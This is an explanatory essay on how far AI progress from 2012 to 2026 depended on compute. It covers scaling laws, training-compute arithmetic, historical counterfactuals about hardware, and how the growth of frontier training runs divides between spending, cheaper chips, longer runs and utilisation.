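# How far the scaling era of AI depended on compute, and how compute shaped the frontier labs

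## Compute, scaling laws and the years from 2012 to 2026

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). AI improved quickly between about 2019 and 2025, while companies mostly trained the same general kind of model with far more compute each time. Many people in the field call this period the scaling era. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs. They came to need chips in quantities that few organisations could afford. Researchers still disagree about how much of the progress came from the chips and how much from new ideas, more data or more money.

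### Operations, parameters and tokens

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a decimal part. AI chips carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses for comparison, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Trends in AI* that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

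A language model is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dataset that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) prepared at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

A training run starts from random parameters. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, and a formula scores how badly it predicted the token that came next. Backpropagation then works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the real text becomes a little more likely. A large run repeats this cycle over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the hope that the regularities a model absorbs this way will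 help it predict text it has not yet seen.

The compute for such a run follows from a short rule:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Backpropagation takes about twice as many, which adds four. Kaplan and colleagues left out some further compute that grows with the context length, because it was small for the models they studied.

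*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. One H100 would need ten years to do that much computation at top speed, and chips run well below their top speed during training. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

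### Pretraining loss and the scaling law

The score in the training cycle is the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.1, the loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, which is 2.3. If it is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The model's loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. It measures only prediction, so a model with a low loss may still fail at a task, though Raschka finds it striking how well the loss tracks the performance that users perceive.

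A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study from the lab DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute can bring the loss below E. The second term, A/N^α, is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third, B/D^β, is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to many small training runs, and they hold only for a given kind of model, dataset and method of splitting text into tokens.

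*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found E ≈ 1.82, A ≈ 482, B ≈ 2,085, α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37. With these exponents, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the second term, and doubling the data removes about a fifth of the third. Each further doubling removes about a fifth of what is left, so returns diminish steadily but never stop. A lab can't just enlarge the model, because the third term shrinks only with more data and would soon make up most of the avoidable loss.

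### Two recommendations for spending a compute budget

Since C ≈ 6ND, a lab with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential guidance on this trade-off in January 2020. They had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data or compute grew, while details such as the network's depth and width hardly mattered. They advised putting most of any new compute into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, and stopping training long before the model had learned all it could from the data. Under this rule, a lab with ten times the compute would make its model about five and a half times larger and train it on less than twice the text.

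The industry roughly followed this approach. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet both were trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer two years later. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways, and all three suggested that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a lab should then train a model about three times larger on about three times the text. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and which engineers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. A model that has seen little data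 looks worse on a schedule meant for a long run than on one of the right length, and this distorted the comparison. The earlier models were also much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters.

DeepMind then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. In the refitted formula, Gopher's penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data, while Chinchilla's are about 0.08 each, so the total falls from 0.18 to 0.16. Although that drop looks small, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

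DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at large scale, and one of its three estimates was faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. Their corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods, which strengthens the original recommendation. The ratio has since become somewhat less useful as a guide to commercial practice, because it minimises loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers therefore often train small models on far more text than the ratio implies.

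### What labs use compute for

DeepMind's 400-odd trial models are an example of experiment compute, the compute that goes into research trials. Training compute, in the narrow sense, goes into the final run that produces a finished model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers people. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, because there is no backpropagation. So once a model has handled three times as many tokens in use as it saw in training, running it has taken as much compute as training it did. GPT-3 reaches that point at 900 billion tokens.

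The formulas above apply only to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Afterwards developers usually show the model examples of good answers and then train it with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual RL method to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). The model works through a problem in thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands. It receives a grade only at the end, and that grade serves as the training signal for every step. Each attempt uses a lot of compute and teaches the model fairly little, so RL can take enormous amounts of compute. Sutskever thought that labs might by then be using more compute for RL than for pretraining, but he gave posts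 on Twitter as his source.

Unlike RL, longer reasoning at the time of use leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token uses inference compute. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Dubois discussed the Pro version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was slower than the Thinking version but more likely to be right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates heavier RL, more inference compute and visible reasoning steps to the same few months, around when capabilities began to rise faster, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the acceleration.

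### From AlexNet to teams of agents

The usual starting point is 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and led much of the field to adopt deep learning. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. It processes the tokens of a passage in parallel, which suits AI chips well. Transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, and then GPT-3 reached 175 billion and could learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made language models a mass-market product. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, followed in September 2024. By 2026 models were directing large teams of agents, copies of a model that each do part of a long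 task, with mixed results. The developer Theo Browne, whose review Willison (2026) quoted, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed its many subagents well when asked for a new video game level, but stopped after two hours to ask about the names of two video files.

In the same interview, which appeared on 25 November 2025, Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an "age of research", when people tried things to see what worked, and those from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling". Researchers had found that pretraining gave reliably better results with more compute and data, and companies liked it because it was a low-risk way to invest. Sutskever argued that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". The supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

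These dates are Sutskever's own judgement, and he put "error bars" on them. His judgement carries weight because he co-wrote the AlexNet paper and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. But he also has reason to hope that ideas will count for more than chips. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion, which is small compared with the budgets of the largest labs.

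Figures that OpenAI released a year later fit the scheme rather badly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so most of OpenAI's gains during the supposed age of scaling came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining then picked up almost as soon as Sutskever had declared it over. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an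 artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. Even if the curve is right, it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, and without such a plot nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether more chips or better methods brought the loss down.

The same uncertainty applies to the whole period since 2012. Compute, ideas and data all grew, so it takes some care to determine whether progress depended on compute or only coincided with its growth. Another question is how the need for compute affected the labs' business and their work on safety. The most important question for anyone making plans is how much they could forecast about AI's capabilities from the continued growth of compute and ideas together.

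## What it means for AI progress to depend on compute

The claim that AI progress depended on compute can mean at least four things, which GPT-3 can illustrate. Compute was necessary if nobody could have produced the same abilities with much less of it, given the ideas, data and money of the time. It was sufficient if GPT-3 would have followed once enough chips were available, because everything else already existed or would soon have been developed. It was the binding constraint if adding compute would have sped up progress more than adding anything else. It only sped up progress if people would have reached the same abilities with less compute some years later.

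These claims are easy to confuse. An input can be necessary without being the binding constraint. GPT-3 could not have run without electricity, for example, but cheaper electricity in 2015 probably would not have brought it much sooner. The binding constraint can also change from year to year, so any claim about it needs to include a date.

"Available" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that a big enough machine existed somewhere, that an AI lab could afford one, or that someone was willing to pay to use it this way. A big machine did exist in 2008. Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet from that year, *Roadrunner*, lists a sustained speed of 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the supercomputer of that name, about what one H100 reaches today at lower precision. The machine cost around $120 million and the laboratory wanted it for weapons science, so a language researcher could not have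 borrowed it for a month.

By 2017, at least one AI lab could afford compute on nearly the scale of GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* lists two Go programs DeepMind released that year, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first models to use more than 10^23 FLOP. According to Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3 needed only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Nobody trained a language model with that much compute for another three years.

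### The argument for dependence

The case that progress depended on compute usually rests on three premises:

1. The new capabilities needed very large training runs.
2. Such runs were impossible or unaffordable earlier.
3. Once they were affordable, the ideas would have come.

If progress needed large training runs that were out of reach, compute was necessary. If the ideas would also have come more or less by themselves, the supply of compute largely determined when progress happened. The classic texts on this question are three essays from 2019 and 2020 by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, Sara Hooker (then at Google Research), and Branwen. They disagree about more of the argument than one might expect.

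### Whether the capabilities needed large runs

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, finds the same pattern across seventy years of AI research. Building in researchers' own knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and a general method that could use far more computation overtook their approach. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and vision researchers eventually dropped their hand-designed features for deep learning. Sutton names two general methods that can use more computation in this way, search and learning.

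Sutton's cases are good support for the premise that big advances take a lot of compute, though he chose them and computation won in all of them. His argument is also about which kind of method wins in the long run, not how much compute any given ability requires.

Branwen defends a more specific claim, which he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. He argues that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its design was old for the field and it was still trained to predict the next token. Yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't. Scale is the obvious explanation, since the design had hardly changed. Comparing the two models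 is about as close to a controlled experiment as this history offers, but it can't separate the effects of compute and text, because GPT-3 also trained on much more text.

The best objection is that later methods need far less compute for the same result. Willison quotes January 2026 figures from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Even at top speed, the H100s would perform only 9 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, which Roadrunner could have done in about a day, so the original run was far larger than it had to be.

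Defenders of the premise can reply that people usually learn to do something with less compute by first doing it with more. Branwen gives the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After a long project with many changes along the way, OpenAI trained a second version from scratch with 20% of the training, and it won 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI pointed out that it could not have started with the second version, which depended on everything the team had learned from the first. The reply seems right, and it means that whoever goes first needs large runs. But some of those lessons might have come from small experiments, and nobody knows how many.

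### Whether large runs were out of reach

The history of neural networks before 2012 is the strongest evidence that AI progress depended on compute. Hooker (2020) notes in *The Hardware Lottery* that researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and had deep convolutional networks, the type behind AlexNet, by the 1980s. The field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as promising, a delay Hooker attributes mostly to hardware. An ordinary processor handles instructions one after another and fetches data through a single channel to memory. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which quickly fill that channel and leave the processor idle. Graphics chips can do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same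 task with two cores and four graphics chips.

A count of operations therefore understates how badly off the earlier researchers were, because they lacked the right kind of machine as well as enough speed. Engineers had developed graphics chips for video games, so the chips improved for reasons unrelated to neural networks. This makes it more plausible that compute caused the AI progress of the early 2010s. In later years, AI's success drew money into chips, so the causation ran in both directions.

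Governments had supercomputers and large science budgets, but Branwen's view that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources and scientific budgets looks too strong. BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, ran at about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second and would have needed 36 years to train GPT-3. Training it in one year would have taken 36 such machines at $290 million each, or about $10 billion in total, roughly the price of the Large Hadron Collider. By 2008, ten Roadrunners could have done it in a year for $1.2 billion. Physicists do get budgets this large, but no AI researcher was going to get one.

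The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted this in 1998. He expected the necessary supercomputers to exist long before AI researchers could use them, because the owners would prefer to run physics simulations. AI would have to wait until a workstation costing about $1,000 was powerful enough. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards with a list price of $500 each. In 1999, the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers should be showing intelligence any day now. He concluded that the field was missing something fundamental, but Branwen's simpler explanation is that "no one was trying".

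The pseudonymous blogger dynomight explains why no one was trying huge runs earlier by contrasting language research with the Moon landing. In 1961 American engineers knew the physics and could plan a route to the goal, whereas language researchers in 2000 did not know how to improve their models, what it would cost or how good the results might be. As compute got cheaper, they could run more ambitious experiments. The results attracted more people and money, which led to new ideas and still better results. If this is right, an AI lab could not have justified a huge run until cheap compute had made small ones possible. Progress still depended on compute, but in a weaker sense, since large runs were out of reach partly because nobody had reason to expect them to work.

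Events after GPT-3 support this emphasis on belief. Five months after OpenAI published its results, Branwen noted that no other lab had exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a comparable model that predated GPT-3. He recounts in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that by 2022 several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, and DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale. Google had owned enough chips all along. So unwillingness to pay, rather than a lack of hardware, probably held back the richest companies in 2020.

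Progress may also have depended on the supply of text. GPT-2 was trained on about 40 gigabytes of it, taken from more than eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. One of dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have gathered such a collection in 2005, the year Reddit opened. If web-scale text arrived at about the same time as cheap compute, perhaps the text, rather than the compute, made the difference.

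This objection is serious for academic researchers but weaker for the big web companies. In 2007 Brants and colleagues at Google trained simple language models for machine translation on up to two trillion tokens, more than six times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. These models counted how often short sequences of words occur, which takes very little arithmetic per word. Epoch AI estimates that the larger of two language models from that year took 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 machines, less than a thousandth of what GPT-2 took. So at least one company had the text a decade early but lacked a method that could use compute to make better use of it. The objection shows that compute alone was not sufficient, but it is a much weaker argument against the claim that compute was necessary.

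### Whether the ideas would have come

The three essays differ most on this premise. Sutton takes the ideas for granted, writing that computing power grew enormously and "a means was found to put it to good use". Branwen defends the premise openly: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". In the mid-2000s he had found it ludicrous that a fast enough computer would lead to the right algorithm, and he changed his mind only as deep learning kept working on one problem after another.

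Branwen argues in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that researchers find most ideas by trial and error, whatever they write in their papers. Small changes in a network's settings often decide whether it works at all. A researcher who has compute for only a few attempts will usually see them fail and give up. With more compute, the researcher can keep trying until something works, and only then simplify it and find out why. Good ideas are also forgotten if nobody can test them at a useful size. A forerunner of the ResNet, a very deep network with shortcuts between its layers, appeared in 1988 and worked on small problems, but the field forgot it until 2015.

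Peter Norvig, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, had a similar experience as a student at Berkeley around 1981. After Geoffrey Hinton gave a talk there on neural networks, the students built one. It learned a couple of toy problems, but when they ran it on a real problem overnight and for another day, they got no useful result and returned to their old approach. Branwen estimates that a 2020 graphics chip could do all the arithmetic of that attempt in under a millisecond. Norvig thinks computing power made the biggest difference to deep learning's later success, though he also credits the large labelled image collection ImageNet and several small improvements in method.

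Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that some methods gain a larger advantage as training runs grow. A rough first version of such a method might look no better than a well-tuned alternative in a small test but would clearly outperform it in a large one. More compute would then help researchers recognise good ideas as well as try them.

All of this evidence has the same weakness, because it leaves out ideas that would have suited the chips but that nobody had. Hooker makes a related point that, among ideas people did have, one can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She calls this a hardware lottery. Her example of an idea that may have lost out this way is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors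 but very badly on AI chips, which engineers have tuned for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to language models, where hardware built around the Transformer may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

Hooker's essay supports the claim that AI needed the right hardware, but weakens the idea that the right algorithms follow once the hardware exists. She thinks a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once and can fail if any one of them is missing. She also admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other machines. Someone who thinks progress depended on compute can reply that their argument doesn't require the Transformer, or any other particular idea, as long as some design that could use the compute well enough would have turned up. That reply is more convincing if many designs scale well, but nobody knows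 how many do.

### Sending the Transformer back to 2008

To test the argument, suppose researchers in 2008 had the 2017 Transformer paper but not the chips that came later. The calculation depends on the size of each training run and the speed of the machine. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train. For GPT-2, dynomight collected four estimates between 1.9 × 10^20 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP and settled on 10^21. The lowest estimate assumes a single pass over the data, but OpenAI made several, so the table uses a more cautious 2 × 10^21.

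| Hardware | FLOP per second | Time for GPT-2 | Time for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 2.8 × 10^14 | 12 weeks | 36 years |
| Roadrunner (2008) | 1.03 × 10^15 | 3 weeks | 10 years |
| AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards (2012) | 3.2 × 10^12 | 20 years | 3,100 years |

These times are optimistic. The supercomputer speeds come from a standard test that suits such machines, and a training run would have used less of their capacity. At a third of its listed speed, Roadrunner would need about ten weeks for GPT-2 and 29 years for GPT-3. Its processors would also have had to exchange results constantly during training, and programmers would have had to write all the software for its unusual chips. However, training does not need the double precision used for the speed record, and Roadrunner's accelerators ran about twice as fast in single precision. The calculation for the gaming cards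 is purely hypothetical, because GPT-3's parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each and the two cards had six gigabytes of memory between them.

With the paper in hand, a determined national laboratory could have built something like GPT-2 a decade early. GPT-3 would still have required many machines and more than a billion dollars. Having the idea early would therefore have helped much less at GPT-3's scale than at GPT-2's.

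It is unclear whether anyone would have used Roadrunner for this, because the paper describes a translation system and doesn't suggest that a much larger version would write essays. But the original model used little compute, so a well-equipped lab in 2008 could probably have reproduced it, and good translations might have started the cycle of results and investment that began in earnest ten years later. A note that such models become useful at 10^21 FLOP would have helped even more. dynomight imagines survivors of a lost civilisation who rebuild the technology of 2005 and remember only that one fact, and thinks they would probably develop language models sooner than people actually did.

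### Freezing hardware at 2012

We can also ask how far training could have scaled with the same ideas if chips had stopped improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* describes a tool for calculating how large a training run a given chip could support. With the GTX 580, the card used for AlexNet, the largest run that could finish in three months and keep the cards at over 80% of their achievable speed was 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI notes is enough for a model as big as GPT-4. That run would have needed 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion. Unlike the simple divisions above, the simulation accounts for memory and networking limits, though Epoch AI had to guess some of the delays.

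By the same ratio, GPT-3 would have needed about 50,000 cards. They would have cost $15 million at the $300 each that Epoch AI assumes, or $25 million at the original list price, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. That is still surprisingly close to estimates of the actual cost of GPT-3's training run, which range from about $5 million to over $12 million, and a large company could have paid it.

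Better chips after 2012 were therefore not strictly necessary for GPT-3. They mattered more for later models, since Grok 4's training run was about five times the largest that the old cards could have handled efficiently. The freeze would also have made every experiment on the way to GPT-3 more expensive, so researchers would have had fewer chances to discover that scaling worked. Better hardware seems mainly to have made GPT-3 possible sooner, perhaps by many years.

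### The chips of 2020 without the Transformer

The last case supposes that researchers had the chips but not the Transformer. Before 2017 most language researchers used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), especially a type called the LSTM. An RNN reads a passage one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Each step has to wait for the previous one, which leaves much of an AI chip idle during training. Branwen wrote in 2020 that "even RNNs probably would've worked" at GPT-3's scale, because he thought the Transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency.

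Efficiency can still determine whether a model gets built, though, especially as measurements show the LSTM falling further behind the Transformer as compute grows. If an RNN needed a hundred times GPT-3's compute to match it, training would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and if it needed a thousand times as much, 3 × 10^26. Both figures are smaller than Grok 4's training compute, so chips of the 2020s could in principle have trained such an RNN. But it would have cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and labs found that much money only after GPT-3 had shown what it would buy. A lab that spent $10 million on a giant RNN might well have seen a mediocre result and stopped.

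That outcome assumes that nobody would have thought of the Transformer in the meantime, which is hard to believe. Researchers had already been adding attention, the mechanism at its core, to LSTMs for several years, and only had to remove the recurrent part. Forethought argues that large-scale compute would have made the discovery hard to avoid for long, since at that scale even a badly built Transformer beats an LSTM by a wide margin. A delay of a few years seems more likely than one of decades, although this is a guess that nobody can test. The chips of 2020 were not sufficient without the Transformer, but they made its discovery much more likely.

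## Where the growth in compute came from

A training run can grow because chips get cheaper or because developers spend more on them. If cheaper chips explain most of the growth since 2012, the semiconductor industry set the pace, but if higher spending does, the pace depended on how much companies thought a larger model would be worth. Researchers can measure the two separately, but only roughly.

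### How fast training runs grew

OpenAI published the first widely quoted figure in May 2018 in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a post better known as *AI and Compute*. OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

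OpenAI checked some of its estimates by calculating them in two ways. AlexNet, for example, trained for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. If the cards averaged a third of that speed, they performed 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP in total. Counting the operations in 90 passes over 1.2 million images gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

The trend broke almost at once. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, enough time for nine doublings, so the largest training run should by then have used about 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much.

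Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems and split the history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute roughly followed Moore's law. It then grew much faster as deep learning spread. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies also trained a separate group of models with around a hundred times more compute than the rest, and compute within this group grew more slowly. When the team fitted a single line to their own data for OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had not miscounted, but its period happened to end with a few enormous game-playing systems. The three eras are also open to doubt, because the team picked out the large models by eye and chose a statistical cutoff afterwards.

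Epoch AI stopped using this split in a 2024 update and instead tracked the ten largest models at any given time. The compute used to train these models grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to about 4.2× after 2018. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25. This was an easy test because the growth rate was calculated from data that included GPT-4. A forecaster in June 2020 would have found growth rates between 3.2× and 6.9× a year, which give between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

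| Source and period | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | Largest runs | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2010–2022 | Ordinary scale | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2015–2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

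The last row comes from Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, which gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. This growth rate probably describes 2020 to 2025 better than 2026. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest public estimate of training compute. If training runs had kept growing 5× a year since then, some lab would by now have trained a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. One may well have, but the leading labs no longer publish enough to tell.

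### Money, price-performance, time and utilisation

The compute in a training run is the product of four factors:

C = M × P × T × U

M is the money spent on the machine, and P is its price-performance, the operations per second that each dollar buys at top speed. T is the length of the training run in seconds. U is utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips reach. For example, at Epoch AI's assumed price of $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million, and each dollar buys 4 × 10^10 FLOP per second. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4's training took.

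Epoch AI has measured most of these factors for frontier models since 2018, but it counted chips instead of dollars. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69× a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41×, so the machine's combined top speed grew 2.38×. Epoch AI separately estimates that performance per dollar improved about 1.35× a year. Spending on machines must then have grown about 1.77× a year (2.38 / 1.35).

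| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the machine | 1.77× | 17× |
| Price-performance | 1.35× | 4.5× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 8.4× |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| All four multiplied | 4.0× | 1,050× |

Epoch AI directly measured training compute growing 4.17× a year, or about 1,260× over five years. The two results differ a little because developers disclose different details about different models. The utilisation figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 22 models.

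An independent dataset supports the derived figure for spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines built between 2019 and 2025. The hardware cost of the leading machines grew 1.9× a year and their speed grew 2.5×, which implies that price-performance improved about 1.3× a year. The dataset includes only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, but it is least likely to miss the leading machines, because they are the hardest to hide.

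Cheaper chips alone would therefore have made training runs only 4.5 times larger in five years. At that rate, the thousandfold growth in the table would have taken 23 years.

The table understates the role of money, because a longer run also costs more. Occupying a cluster for six months instead of three uses up twice as much of the cluster's working life, or doubles the rent. Multiplying the growth in spending on the machine by the growth in run length gives growth in the cost of a run of about 2.7× a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated 2.4× a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0× to 2.9×, though it also counted staff and energy. On the table's figures, about 70% of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from paying more for each run. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of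 the growth since 2010 to spending.

Better chips still mattered, since the same budgets would have bought much less compute without them. Their price-performance improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for average growth of 1.49× a year since 2023.

Spending and price-performance can keep growing for a long time, but utilisation cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation for graphics chips in 2018, and Pilz and colleagues assumed 40% for more recent runs. Going from 40% to 100% would increase compute by only a factor of 2.5.

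### Why longer runs stop paying

According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. The limit on training time is economic, because a lab that wants a model by a certain date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with older methods and chips. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, and that chips improve 1.35× a year. A month of training therefore becomes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as effective with each year a lab waits.

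A simple formula shows the trade-off. If a run lasts L years and has to end on a fixed date, its value is proportional to:

L × 4.05^(−L)

The first part grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier. The product is highest at L = 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months). That matches Epoch AI's estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. An 18-month run would achieve about 70% as much as the best run, only slightly more than a three-month run.

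The curve is quite flat near the top. A six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum with 30% less chip time, so a lab that pays for its chips has reason to stop well before nine months. But the formula assumes that everything stays fixed once training begins. Epoch AI thinks labs can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, and a lab that could also adopt new methods mid-run would lose less by starting early.

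On current trends, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year, unless labs added chips faster to compensate.

### A run's share of the world's chips

Labs can add chips faster than the industry makes them only by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. That total grew about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume and ChatGPT had set off a rush for chips.

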